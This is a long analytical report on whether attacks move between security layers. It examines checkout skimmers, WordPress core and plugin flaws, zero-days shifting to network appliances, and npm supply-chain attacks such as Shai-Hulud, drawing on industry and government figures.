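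Automatic detection could make it possible to survey many online shops for skimmers. In *Adversarially Robust and Interpretable Magecart Malware Detection*, Pereira, Gouveia and colleagues (2025) trained machine-learning models to tell malicious scripts from harmless ones by what they do when they run. The models performed well on real scripts, but even an accurate detector can overcount something rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 shops have a skimmer, and a detector catches 99 percent of skimmers but wrongly flags 1 percent of clean shops. It would flag 99 infected shops and 999 clean ones. Counting every alarm would overestimate the number of infected shops about elevenfold, so someone has to check the alarms by hand.

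### Rules for checkout-page scripts

Since 31 March 2025, PCI DSS has required shops to keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages with a reason for each, approve them, and have a way to check that nobody has altered them. Shops have also had to run a check, normally at least once a week, that looks for unauthorised changes to the page as the customer's browser receives it and alerts staff to any it finds.

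If British Airways had run such a check, it should have caught the altered file within seven days instead of fifteen, preventing about half of the thefts, assuming customers booked at a steady rate. A check every few minutes would have prevented nearly all of them. But an attacker with an administrator's password might be able to switch off the check or change the approved copy of the script, so the rule works best when the monitoring runs on a separate system.

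Some small shops embed a payment company's form in their page, which keeps the card number out of reach of the shop's own scripts. These shops can skip both requirements if they confirm that their site isn't open to script attacks. The surrounding page is a possible next target, because an attacker who controls it can replace the real form with a fake one, and the payment company's security won't prevent that.

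Fraud statistics can't yet show whether the rules have worked. The American debit figures published in December 2025 cover 2023, before the rules were mandatory. If later figures show a fall in remote fraud, it could have another cause. When more banks ask buyers to prove their identity, stolen card numbers become harder to use, so fraud can fall even if just as many checkout pages contain skimmers. To test the rules, researchers would need to count infected checkout pages before and after March 2025, ideally comparing shops that had to follow the rules with similar shops that didn't.

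## WordPress: the core program and its plugins

WordPress is a free program for building and running websites. Its developers write the core, while outside companies and volunteers write plugins, which add functions such as an online shop, and themes, which control how a site looks. People in the industry often say that hardening the core drove attackers to the plugins. The software company Swif, for instance, writes that automatic updates have largely solved the problem of unpatched core software and that third-party code is "exactly where the risk has moved".

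### What a plugin flaw gives an attacker

When someone visits a WordPress site, the core loads every active plugin and runs it in the same process. Plugins therefore have "limitless access to the webserver" (Kasturi, Fuller and colleagues, 2022, *Mistrust Plugins You Must*). They also share the core's database, whose password is in a configuration file that holds most of the site's secrets, according to Synacktiv's *WordPress for Security Audit*.

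No sandbox separates a plugin from the core. If a photo gallery plugin has a flaw that lets strangers run their own code, that code can read the customer records or create a new administrator. This gives the attacker much the same control as a flaw in the core would.

Mass attackers would probably have attacked weak plugins even if the core had stayed weak too, because an automated scan can try flaws in both with little extra effort. Based on crime research, we would expect many attacks to move to plugins once the core becomes hard to attack, since both layers offer the same reward, but that reasoning assumes attackers have to choose between them.

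### How the core became harder to attack

The most important defence has been automatic updates. Since WordPress 3.7, released in October 2013, the core has by default installed its own security fixes without waiting for the site's owner. The developers also adapt fixes for old versions, so owners who avoid major upgrades still get them. For one flaw in September 2026, they patched the current version and 24 older branches going back to 4.7, released in 2016, according to Help Net Security's *WordPress 7.1.2 fixes critical unauthenticated path traversal vulnerability (CVE-2026-87902)* (2026).

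Plugins get much less of this protection. Kasturi and colleagues checked their methods on 120 sites, half of them with known infections, and only 23 percent of the plugins on those sites were fully up to date. Site owners also can't install a fix that the developer hasn't written. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) found that 46 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2025 had no fix when they became public.

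### What the flaw counts measure

The latest yearly count of flaws by component also comes from Patchstack, which recorded 11,334 new flaws in 2025, 91 percent of them in plugins and 9 percent in themes. Only six were in the core, all of low priority. Patchstack sells rules that block attacks on known WordPress flaws, so it benefits when people worry about plugins.

Two earlier counts for comparison come from *Plugins And Themes Responsible For 96% Of WordPress Security 2020 Vulnerabilities*, by Patchstack's chief executive, Sild (2021), and from Wordfence and WPScan's *2021 Mid Year WordPress Security Report* (2021). The 2020 figure for the core program is calculated from Sild's percentage.

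| Period | New flaws | Share in plugins and themes | Number in the core | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 582 | 96% | About 23 | Sild |
| January to June 2021 | 602 | 99.5% | 3 | Wordfence and WPScan |
| 2025 | 11,334 | 99.9% | 6 | Patchstack |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because, as Wordfence's *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025) warns, some companies count one flaw several times if it affects several pieces of software. Even so, the yearly count of core flaws fell by about 17 between 2020 and 2025, while the count for plugins and themes rose by more than 10,700. That increase can't have come from flaws or attention moving over from the core on anything close to a one-for-one basis.

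Much of the increase in reported WordPress flaws probably comes from people looking harder for them. Wordfence and WPScan gave this explanation for the jump in 2021, when the half-year count had already passed WPScan's total for all of 2020. In January 2026, Wordfence was offering researchers up to $31,200 for a single plugin or theme flaw, and it added 321 flaws to its database in one week (Wordfence, 2026). By comparison, WPMU DEV, a company that sells plugins, once searched eight years of public reports and found only 288 that concerned WordPress. Patchstack recorded more high-severity flaws in 2025 than in the previous two years combined, largely because of flaws in paid plugins and themes, which it made a special effort to examine that year.

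Plugins also dominate the counts because there are so many of them. According to SolidWP, WordPress.org offered more than 70,000 plugins and themes in 2022. With that many add-ons, the 2025 flaws average about one for every six, while the core had six. This doesn't mean the core is less secure, since it is much larger than most plugins, but it does show that the 91 percent figure is of little use for judging any one plugin.

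Plugins vary widely in quality. SolidWP found that about 2 percent of add-ons accounted for 99 percent of the flaws in 2022. In 2016, the German company RIPS Technologies scanned all 47,959 plugins in the official directory and found flaws in 8,800 of them (SiliconANGLE, *Research finds WordPress security flaws exist but not as bad as thought*, 2016). Among plugins with more than 500 lines of code, 43 percent had at least one medium-severity flaw. With so many weak plugins, attackers would have found some to exploit however secure the core was.

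### Which flaws attackers used

Patchstack separately ranks flaws by the number of attacks it blocked against each in 2025. The top ten were all in plugins, and six dated from 2023 or 2024, which fits the tendency of work-averse attackers to reuse old exploits.

The ranking is better evidence than a count of flaws, but it is biased towards plugins. Patchstack activates a rule only on sites that have the flaw the rule covers. If a site's core has updated itself, the rules for old core flaws are inactive there, and attempts to exploit those flaws presumably go uncounted. Attackers could be trying old core flaws on every site they scan without those attempts appearing in the top ten.

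Lists based on CVE numbers can have the opposite bias. Many plugin flaws never get a number, as Ullrich (2026) notes in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*, so these lists can miss attacks on plugins.

### Figures from before 2013

Older figures, which mostly count flaws rather than attacks, suggest that plugins had become the main source of flaws years before October 2013. If automatic updates pushed attackers towards plugins, the change should have come after that date. IBM found that 81 percent of web application flaws in 2009 affected plug-ins rather than the base platform, though its figure covers more than WordPress. In Dark Reading's *Web Applications See Sharp Rise In Attacks*, a researcher at HP says that most flaws in WordPress, Joomla and Drupal were in the core from 2006 until about 2009. After bad publicity, the core developers improved their code, but plugin developers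 lagged behind.

This supports a weaker version of the claim, that better core code around 2009, not the later updates, made plugins the weakest layer. But it doesn't show that any attacker moved, because the figures are shares, and improving the core would have raised the plugins' share even if no attacker had.

Attackers did exploit flaws in the core program in those years. According to IBM, a large attack in April 2010 hit WordPress sites hosted by GoDaddy through flaws in old versions of the program. The infected sites redirected visitors to pages that attacked their computers. Automatic updates should have made this kind of attack much harder, so the core probably saw fewer successful attacks after 2013.

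The evidence lacks a count of attacks on the WordPress core and its plugins from before and after automatic updates began. Joomla would have made a useful comparison because its core didn't yet update itself. If automatic updates had displaced attacks, those on WordPress plugins should have grown faster than those on Joomla's add-ons. There is also no equivalent of Proofpoint's tracking of email criminals. Displacement from the core to plugins is plausible, but these figures fail the timing test for automatic updates and can't show whether the same attackers were involved.

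### Malicious plugins

A plugin can also be dangerous because someone has added malicious code to it. Kasturi and colleagues built a tool called YODA to find such plugins. CodeGuard, which sells website backups, gave them access to nightly copies of 410,122 WordPress sites from July 2012 to July 2020. YODA identified each plugin's files, then traced how data moved through the code to detect 14 kinds of malicious behaviour, such as inserting spam into pages. In a trial on 120 sites, it found all 84 malicious plugins and wrongly flagged five harmless ones.

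Across the full set, YODA found 47,337 malicious plugins (a figure that includes themes) on 24,931 sites, or about 6 percent of the sites. The researchers sorted them by origin:

| Origin | Malicious plugins | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless at first, infected after installation | 40,533 | 18,034 |
| Pirated copies, usually of paid plugins | 8,525 | 5,244 |
| Legitimate marketplaces | 3,685 | 1,345 |
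| Planted by an attacker | 2,814 | 1,201 |

The rows add up to more than the total because a plugin from one source can later pick up an infection from another. The top row matters most for displacement. YODA counted a plugin in that row only if the site already contained another malicious plugin, so most of these cases show what attackers did after getting in. The attackers could have first got in through the core, a flawed plugin or a stolen password.

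With plugins from legitimate marketplaces, by contrast, attackers got in through the plugin itself. In a campaign that began in 2016 and lasted four and a half years, a spammer bought several WordPress plugins and released updates containing spam code. Other attackers altered plugins without buying them. Wordfence's *Developer Accounts Compromised Due to Credential Reuse in WordPress.org Supply Chain Attack* describes intruders who got into developers' accounts through reused passwords, a problem that package registries also face. In both cases, site owners who installed updates promptly received the malicious code sooner. Automatic updates are therefore a riskier defence for plugins than for the core, because site owners have to trust thousands of separate developers.

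YODA can't show whether hardening the core encouraged any of this. It didn't measure attacks on the core, and malicious plugins were already present in July 2012, the first month of the data and 15 months before WordPress introduced automatic updates. New malicious plugins peaked in March 2020, but the number of sites in the data had also grown. CodeGuard deletes the files of customers who leave, so the data for the early years cover only sites whose owners stayed.

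### The core flaws of 2026

In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber found a way to take over a standard WordPress site without an account, even if the site had no plugins. The attack combined two flaws in the core. CVE-2026-63030 let a request bypass the checks meant for it, and CVE-2026-60137 then let that request insert commands into a database query. An attacker could then create an administrator account and run code on the server.

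Kues found the chain with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) explains that he gave the model WordPress's source code and told it to search for at least six hours, using up to four AI agents at a time. The work took about ten hours and cost about $25, according to the company's later article, *wp2shell* (2026). The $25 excludes Kues' time and any failed searches by other people, but it is far less than the $500,000 in the first article's title.

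In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker ignores routes that cost too much. A defender who closes a route by making it expensive can't assume it will stay closed, because better tools for finding flaws can make it cheap again. Criminals could also have used those tools to search for flaws.

WordPress released a fix on July 17 and forced automatic updates on affected versions. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) dates the first probes to that evening. A researcher at the security company watchTowr said in The Hacker News' *WordPress wp2shell Exploitation Grows as Public Exploit Fuels Mass Scanning* (2026) that attackers were breaking in by the early hours of the next morning.

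Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports more than 11 million blocked attempts on the sites of its paying firewall customers alone. Yet Wordfence's clean-up team saw no surge in compromised sites, and because the company sells clean-up services, it had no commercial reason to play down the damage. WatchTowr did see widespread effects among its own clients, so the attack still did considerable harm.

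Only versions 6.9 and 7.0 had the full chain of flaws, which limited the damage, and many sites running them updated automatically. WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg wrote in *Important Security Update* (2026) that hosting companies and content delivery networks, which pass traffic between sites and visitors, had started blocking the attack before the fix came out. Plugins rarely get such a coordinated response. In Patchstack's 2025 tests, hosting companies' defences stopped only 26 percent of attacks on WordPress flaws.

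Some intruders used the core flaws to install malicious plugins. The University of Toronto's *CanSSOC advisory* mentions a web shell (a script that lets an attacker run commands on the server) disguised as a plugin called CMSmap. Someone searching the site's files later could easily record this as a plugin attack, even though the intruder got in through the core.

The July chain was one of several security problems in WordPress core that year. In March, the developers fixed ten security issues, but some of the fixes were incomplete and required a further release, *WordPress 6.9.4 Release*. *WordPress 7.0.3 release* fixed another twelve in August. One more in September and at least one in October brought the year's total to 26 or more, compared with the six Patchstack counted for 2025. Closer scrutiny probably explains much of the rise, as it does for plugins.

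The full July chain had existed only since version 6.9 in December 2025, so new code had opened a route into a program with a strong security record. The September flaw was older and had been in every version since 4.7, nearly ten years earlier. Attackers began testing it about five hours after the fix, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are targeting a critical WordPress flaw, so be on your guard*.

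October's flaw was in the update process. During a full core update, a temporary copy of WordPress could be open to attack, normally for only a few seconds. WordPress rated the flaw's severity low, while Wordfence rated it 8.1 out of 10. Rescana's *WordPress Core 7.1.4 Fixes an Unauthenticated Upgrade-Window Race RCE (CVE-2026-119977)* (2026) reported no known successful break-ins as of October 31. A few days later, the US government added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Confirms Hackers Exploiting WordPress Core Flaw During Software Upgrades* (2026). Turning off automatic updates to avoid this brief risk would have left a site open to the July attack until someone updated it by hand.

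## Zero-day attacks: from browsers to network appliances

Attackers began probing WordPress sites within hours of the July and September fixes in 2026. Zero-day attacks, by contrast, happen before a fix exists. They usually take more money or skill, so counts of them mostly reflect the work of spies, surveillance companies and the richest criminal gangs. In Google's yearly counts, browsers have become less common targets since 2021 and 2022, while products made for companies have become more common ones. One possible explanation is that safer browsers pushed these attackers towards network appliances, the devices that connect a company's network to the internet.

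### What appliances do and why they are hard to monitor

A VPN gateway lets staff reach the company's network from home. A firewall decides which traffic may enter or leave, and a mail gateway checks incoming email for spam and malware. The industry calls these appliances edge devices. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency and its partners, also lists routers and load balancers, which spread traffic over several servers. Many of these devices must accept connections from the internet to do their job. Because employees may connect to a VPN gateway from anywhere, such as a hotel, strangers can reach it too.

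Companies protect laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on each machine and records which programs start, which files they change and where they connect. It sends these records to a central system and can stop a program that behaves like malware.

Most appliances can't run such a program. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report by Google's incident investigators, explains that manufacturers give them a minimal operating system to save computing power for traffic. It says they also have little storage beyond what their settings and necessary programs need. An appliance may not record what administrators do, and any records it keeps usually stay on the device. A security team that suspects a break-in may not find enough evidence to confirm it.

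### Google's figures

The table uses the latest totals from Charrier and colleagues. The enterprise figure for 2023 comes from an earlier count, and the last row is the total minus the two rows above it.

| Zero-days in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Enterprise products | About 36 (37%) | 36 (46%) | 43 (48%) |
| Operating systems | 33 (33%) | 31 (40%) | 39 (43%) |
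| Browsers and everything else | About 31 (31%) | 11 (14%) | 8 (9%) |

Browsers accounted for at most 11 zero-days in 2024 and 8 in 2025. RedGem's *Google Reports 75 Zero-Days Exploited in 2024* quotes Google's researchers as saying that browser zero-days fell by about a third in 2024, so there were probably no more than 17 in 2023. If browser zero-days fell from 17 to 8 while those in enterprise products rose by seven, enterprise zero-days seem to have replaced most of the lost browser ones.

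Appliances account for very little of that gain. In the original 2024 count, 20 of the 33 enterprise zero-days were in security and networking products, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Cyber spies responsible for largest share of zero-day exploitation, says Google*. In 2025 the number was 21 of 43, including 14 that Charrier and colleagues place in edge devices. Zero-days in other enterprise software rose from 13 to 22. Google has since added three enterprise zero-days to its 2024 total. If at least one of those was in a security or networking product, that category didn't grow in 2025.

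### How Google counts and what it misses

Google's researchers assign each zero-day to the year the flaw became public. They use their own investigations and outside reports they consider reliable, though they can't confirm every outside report. Totals for past years change when someone discovers an old attack. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reported 97 zero-days for 2023. That total was 98 a year later and is now 100.

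Revisions can also lower a total. Stone and Sadowski called 2021 the record year, with 106 zero-days, but Charrier and colleagues now say the record was 100, in 2023, so Google must have cut at least six from the 2021 figure. With revisions that large, a rise from 20 to 21 zero-days in security and networking products is too small to show a real increase.

The count also leaves out attacks that use flaws that already have a fix. Google (2023) warned that the number of zero-days alone is a poor measure of how much exploitation occurs, since attackers don't need new flaws when easier methods work as well. In 2022, for example, some Android phone makers had not passed on available fixes, so attackers could still use known flaws on their phones.

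Appliance owners create the same opportunity by patching late, and Mandiant has seen attackers repeatedly reuse old flaws in these devices. In late 2025, Google's researchers obtained an exploit for a SonicWall remote-access appliance that combined three flaws. SonicWall had already fixed two of them, one in March 2024 without giving it a CVE number. Zero-day counts therefore probably understate attacks on appliances, even when investigators detect those attacks.

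### Spyware vendors and spies

Google could link only 34 of the 75 zero-days in its original 2024 count to an attacker, according to RedGem. Among those it could link in 2025, commercial surveillance vendors and their customers accounted for more than state espionage groups did, for the first time since Google began tracking them. These vendors sell spyware, mostly for watching specific people, and they kept attacking phones and browsers.

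As browsers and phones became harder to attack, some attackers chained more flaws together. Charrier and colleagues examined several exploits from 2025 that broke out of a browser's sandbox. All of them used flaws in the operating system or in hardware-specific components rather than in the sandbox's general design. One attack on Android phones combined three flaws, one each in Chrome's page-rendering code, graphics code and the Linux kernel. Some of the increase in operating system zero-days, from 31 to 39, may therefore come from attacks that began in the browser.

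Other attackers settled for less access. Researchers found malicious image files aimed at a Samsung phone service that automatically scans pictures. The service processed images without a sandbox, and its image library lacked several standard protections. An attacker needed only one flaw to reach all the photos and videos the phone had indexed. Google hasn't confirmed that attackers used this flaw before it was fixed, but the case shows that an attacker can get valuable data without breaking through a phone's best defences.

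The China-linked groups concentrated on appliances. Google linked 12 zero-days to them in 2023, 5 in 2024 and at least 10 in 2025. Just over half of the 2025 zero-days it attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024) had already described China-linked attackers as increasingly targeting edge devices and other systems without endpoint monitoring.

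The claim that the same attackers moved from browsers to appliances therefore has little support. Spyware vendors did not move to appliances, and the groups attacking appliances had been doing so for years. Some spies might still have used browser exploits instead if browsers had not become harder to attack. Testing this would require data on each group's zero-days by product, from before browsers became harder to attack onward.

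### Endpoint monitoring as a cause

There is better evidence that spies shifted from monitored laptops and servers to appliances. Attackers have long entered networks through edge devices, but once inside, they used to do most of their work on ordinary computers. Mandiant now sees them doing more of it on the network devices.

A China-linked group that Google calls UNC5807, whose activity resembles that of the group Salt Typhoon, attacked telecoms companies this way. It used the devices' built-in functions to copy passing traffic, which gave it passwords and information of intelligence value. Spies would otherwise have taken such data from workstations and servers, so the group was pursuing the same aim at a different layer. The browser explanation lacks this match in aims.

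Another group, UNC5221, used two zero-days in the same VPN product within three months. It used passwords from the appliance's settings to log in to backup and virtualisation systems. Virtualisation systems run many simulated computers on one physical machine, and like appliances they often lack endpoint monitoring. The group's move to these systems is some evidence that it chose appliances partly because they are unmonitored, and not only because they face the internet. But backup and virtualisation systems also hold passwords and copies of other machines, so they would have been attractive even with monitoring.

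Intruders who avoid monitored machines seem to go undetected for longer. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's report, Kutscher (2026) writes that intruders using the Brickstorm malware on appliances went undetected for nearly 400 days. The median time undetected was 14 days for all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations and 122 days for espionage cases. These comparisons exaggerate the advantage of targeting appliances if the groups behind Brickstorm are also more skilled than most.

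The timing is harder to establish because companies adopted endpoint monitoring gradually, so there is no single date around which to compare attacks. Mandiant expects spies to keep moving away from monitored computers as defences there improve, but its evidence comes from cases it has investigated and doesn't include a yearly count of intrusions that stayed on network devices. Endpoint monitoring has plausibly pushed spies towards those devices, but nobody has measured how much of their activity moved.

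Endpoint monitoring also can't explain the growth in attacks on business software. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, which companies use to run their operations and share documents. Companies can normally install monitoring software on the servers that run these programs. In 2024, the four most exploited flaws were all in edge devices, according to CyberScoop (2025).

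The potential reward better explains these attacks. One group exploited the Oracle software, copied companies' documents, and demanded money weeks later. A central business system can hold more data useful for extortion than a firewall does. Google attributed nine zero-days to financially motivated criminals in 2025, five in 2024, and ten in 2023, so these groups have a long-standing interest in zero-days too.

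### Other possible causes

Sandboxing probably explains much of the fall in browser zero-days but not the attacks on appliances, because different groups carry those out.

Old code helps to explain why appliances are easy to attack. Eclypsium (2026) reports that Pat Opet, the head of security at JPMorganChase, blames their "legacy architecture". Half of the critical flaws that the bank dealt with in the previous year were on devices at the edge of its network. Eclypsium sells protection for such devices, but Google's findings are consistent with its account. Charrier and colleagues found that many of the exploited flaws came from basic mistakes, such as failing to check input or users' permissions. Attackers can often exploit these mistakes without having to corrupt a program's memory, which is difficult.

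But the code was presumably already old ten years ago, so its age alone can't explain an increase in attacks. Its age could still have determined where spies went after endpoint monitoring made ordinary computers riskier for them, since the attacker in Böhme and Moore's model takes the next cheapest route.

Better detection might also explain some of the increase. Breached Company, summarising Google's 2024 review, lists improved detection and more frequent disclosure as likely reasons why the totals are higher than before 2021. Once investigators learned that spies were hiding in appliances, they had more reason to search them, which would raise the number of known attacks even if spies were no more active. The lack of monitoring on the devices, however, keeps that number too low. It's impossible to tell from the count alone which effect changed more from one year to the next.

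### Breach figures from Verizon and Mandiant

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches, using cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and incident investigators. In the 2025 edition, exploits started 20 percent of all breaches, a share that had grown by 34 percent (Verizon, 2025). Edge devices and VPNs made up 22 percent of the targets in those breaches, up from 3 percent, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*.

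Multiplying these shares gives a rough estimate of edge devices' share of all breaches, which rose from about 0.45 percent (3 percent of 15 percent) to 4.4 percent (22 percent of 20 percent). Changes in the number of other kinds of attack are unlikely to explain all of an increase that large.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, most of them from the year to autumn 2025. Attackers got in through exploits in 31 percent of the 19,905 breaches analyzed for entry point, and through stolen or guessed login details in 13 percent. Exploits had never before been the most common entry point. Network devices were involved in 5 percent of all breaches, up from 1.5 percent the year before, while the share involving laptops and other user devices fell from 8 to just under 5 percent.

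The recorded share of breaches involving network devices rose from 1.5 to 5 percent, while the share for user devices fell by almost as much. Eclypsium points out that Verizon now records some remote-access cases under network devices that it used to record under servers. The 4.4 percent estimate from the 2025 edition suggests that the old system hid many attacks on appliances. If so, most of the rise comes from the new system, and appliances were involved in roughly the same share of breaches in both years. The 4.4 and 5 percent figures use different definitions, so they are only roughly comparable.

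Google's count of zero-days in security and networking products was also flat between 2024 and 2025, and flaws in edge devices dropped out of Mandiant's three most exploited. Attacks on appliances therefore seem to have grown sharply by 2024 and then levelled off as a share of all attacks. Mandiant's broader figures don't show a larger share of intrusions starting with exploits in 2025 either. Exploits began about a third of the intrusions it investigated in 2024, and 32 percent of those with a known cause in 2025.

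### Government directives and the 2026 figures

Governments have begun to treat appliances as a layer that needs its own defences. In 2025, CISA ordered US federal agencies to find all their Cisco firewalls from two product families, check them for signs of a break-in, disconnect those Cisco no longer supported, and update the rest. In October it issued another emergency order, about products from F5, which makes load balancers. FedRAMP (2025), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, asked cloud companies to check for the same products.

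A broader directive followed in February 2026, covering edge devices that no longer receive security fixes from their makers. Agencies had to update any such device immediately if a supported version was available and the update wouldn't disrupt essential work. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, the directive gave agencies three months to inventory the devices, a year to remove those whose support had already ended, and 18 months to remove the other unsupported ones. The directive also applies to network hardware that contractors manage for agencies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

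Replacing these devices should stop attackers from using old flaws that will never get a fix. It will do less against groups like UNC5221, which used zero-days in a product its maker still supported. Faster patching has the same limitation. Mandiant estimates that attackers first exploited a flaw an average of seven days before its fix in 2025, compared with 63 days after it in 2018.

Patching still matters after a fix is released, because more attackers then start using the flaw. Owners of appliances had done better than average. In Verizon's 2025 edition, they had completely fixed about 54 percent of flaws in edge devices, compared with 38 percent of known exploited flaws in all products. The edge device figure was based on 17 flaws, according to Tenable (2025), which supplied data for the report. In the 2026 edition, the figure for all products fell to 26 percent. The median time to a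 complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The typical company also had 50 percent more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier.

Better records would address the reason spies prefer appliances. Mandiant recommends sending appliance logs to a central system and keeping records of administrators' actions for at least a year, instead of the usual 90 days. Records kept for only a year would still miss the start of a 400-day intrusion.

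The directives could make attacks on appliances appear to increase, because agencies that search their firewalls for intruders will find some who broke in years ago. It is too early to see any effect in the statistics. The newest breach data in Verizon's 2026 edition date from autumn 2025, before the February directive, and Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that they also predate the latest AI models. Agencies have until February 2027 to remove devices whose support had already ended.

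## Package registries: from stolen passwords to build systems

An attacker who breaks into a network appliance usually reaches one company, but altering a popular software package can give an attacker a way into thousands, because many programmers build it into their own programs.

A package is a bundle of ready-made code, and a package registry is a public site where programmers publish and download packages. The largest registry, npm, holds JavaScript code and belongs to GitHub, where many developers also store their source code. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the equivalent for Python. Most packages depend on others, so a developer who installs ten might receive several hundred, nearly all written by strangers. When a package's author publishes a new version, other people's programs can include it the next time someone builds them. By default, npm has run any install script that came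 with a package, so malicious code could start as soon as the download finished.

The accounts of a few maintainers, the people who look after packages, are very valuable to attackers. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) simulated training and vetting npm's most influential maintainers. Vetting about 140 of them would have halved the average number of unvetted people a package implicitly trusted.

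A build system turns source code into a finished package, tests it and often publishes it. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, developers list the steps in a file called a workflow, which a rented computer runs in response to events such as an outsider proposing a change. To publish the package, the workflow needs secrets, typically an access token for the registry and often keys to the company's cloud servers. A token is a long string that works like a password, but because the workflow runs unattended, nobody is there to enter a second code, and the token alone is enough to publish. Anyone who gets a line of their own code into a workflow with access to the token can copy it.

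### Compulsory two-factor login

In 2021, attackers took over the npm packages ua-parser-js, coa and rc. GitHub (2021) wrote that such takeovers were rarer than malware published from attackers' own accounts but could spread much further. It also reported that some of the hijacked accounts lacked two-factor login. GitHub then made two-factor login compulsory for maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents from 1 February 2022, and of the top 500 from 31 May. Maintainers of packages with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents were to follow later that year, according to GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account* (2022). PyPI began requiring two-factor login for all users on 1 January 2024.

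Nearly all the measured benefits are adoption figures. Tech Newsday's *GitHub Issues Compulsory 2FA Transition For Developers* (2022) reports that only 6.44 percent of npm users had a second factor in May 2022. In March 2023, GitHub introduced a separate rule for people who contribute code, and GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95 percent of those told to enrol that year did so. By August 2024, more than 140,000 PyPI users had a second factor, including about 80 percent of those who had logged in that year (PyPI, 2024).

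None of these figures shows how many takeovers the rules prevented, though they probably prevented some. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2024) describes intruders who seem to have had the right passwords from the start, since PyPI saw no unusual burst of login attempts. A second factor would have stopped them. But neither GitHub nor PyPI compared the number of takeovers before and after its rule, so nobody can calculate how many attacks the rules could have displaced.

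### Phishing that captured the second factor

When GitHub announced the npm rule, the registry's only second factor was a short-lived code from an app on the user's phone. A phishing site can get around this by passing the victim's password to npm, asking the victim for the code, and submitting it before it expires. npm later added security keys and passkeys, which respond only to the web address where the user registered them and so don't work on a phishing site.

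In September 2025, the maintainer Josh Junon received an email from npmjs.help with a request to update two-factor settings before the 10th. Junon followed the link and entered a username, password and code. The attackers then published malicious versions of 20 npm packages, including chalk and debug, which together had over 2 billion weekly downloads, according to The Hacker News (2025). The same email deceived a member of the team behind DuckDB, a database program. The team told Socket, a security company, that the fake site was a pixel-perfect copy of npm's and that the member had logged in with the second factor as usual. The attackers altered four DuckDB packages, and the team noticed within four hours, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59037* (2025).

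The malicious code ran in the browsers of people who visited websites built with these packages. When someone sent cryptocurrency, the code replaced the recipient's address with a similar-looking one belonging to the attackers. People downloaded the altered versions more than 2.5 million times, yet the attackers made only about $500, according to JFrog's *New compromised packages identified in largest npm attack in history*. Socket put the figure at about $600.

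These attackers still targeted the hardened layer. They took over maintainers' accounts as before and only added a step to the theft, which is a change of method, not target, in Guerette's scheme.

### The Shai-Hulud worm

On 14 September 2025, within days of the phishing attack, GitHub learned of a worm in npm, later called Shai-Hulud. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials and copied them to a public GitHub page. It then used the developer's npm credentials to publish infected versions of their other packages. The login rules did little to stop the worm, because publishing with a token doesn't require a second factor. *Small World with High Risks* had warned of token theft in 2019, citing an earlier attack on a package called eslint-scope.

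CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) says the worm compromised over 500 packages. A press article reposted in Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so CISA's figure may be a count of versions.

A second outbreak on 24 November was larger. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages, with over 20 million combined weekly downloads, and at least 500 GitHub users whose data the worm had stolen. The worm could infect up to 100 packages for each npm token it found.

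This outbreak also began partly in build systems. One victim was PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use websites. Its workflow for assigning reviewers ran code from any proposed change, even a stranger's. An attacker used it to steal an automated account's token, then took the npm publishing credentials and released malicious packages, which stayed up for roughly five hours, according to ilert. The workflow had been in place for 74 days, according to the security company Aikido.

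The largest known loss came a month later. Trust Wallet, which makes a browser extension for storing cryptocurrency, said the November worm had probably exposed its GitHub secrets, including a key for uploading the extension to Google's Chrome Web Store. With that key, the attacker could publish a malicious version without the company's manual review (The Hacker News, 2025). The malicious version drained about $8.5 million from 2,520 wallets, according to SC Media's *Nearly $8.5M pilfered from Trust Wallet in Shai Hulud malware attack*. That is about 14,000 times as much as the September phishers made, even though the phishers' packages had about a hundred times as many weekly downloads as the worm's.

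### Short-lived tokens and trusted publishing

In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, published after the first worm, GitHub said it would replace one-time codes with security keys and passkeys, which would have stopped the September phishing. It would also limit publishing tokens to seven days and encourage maintainers to switch to trusted publishing, which needs no stored token.

Maintainers asked for changes, and GitHub responded with timelines and a phased introduction (Gooding, *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub’s New npm Security Plan*, 2025). From mid-October, new publishing tokens expired after seven days by default, but maintainers could choose up to 90 days. Previously there had been no maximum (GitHub, *Strengthening npm security*, 2025).

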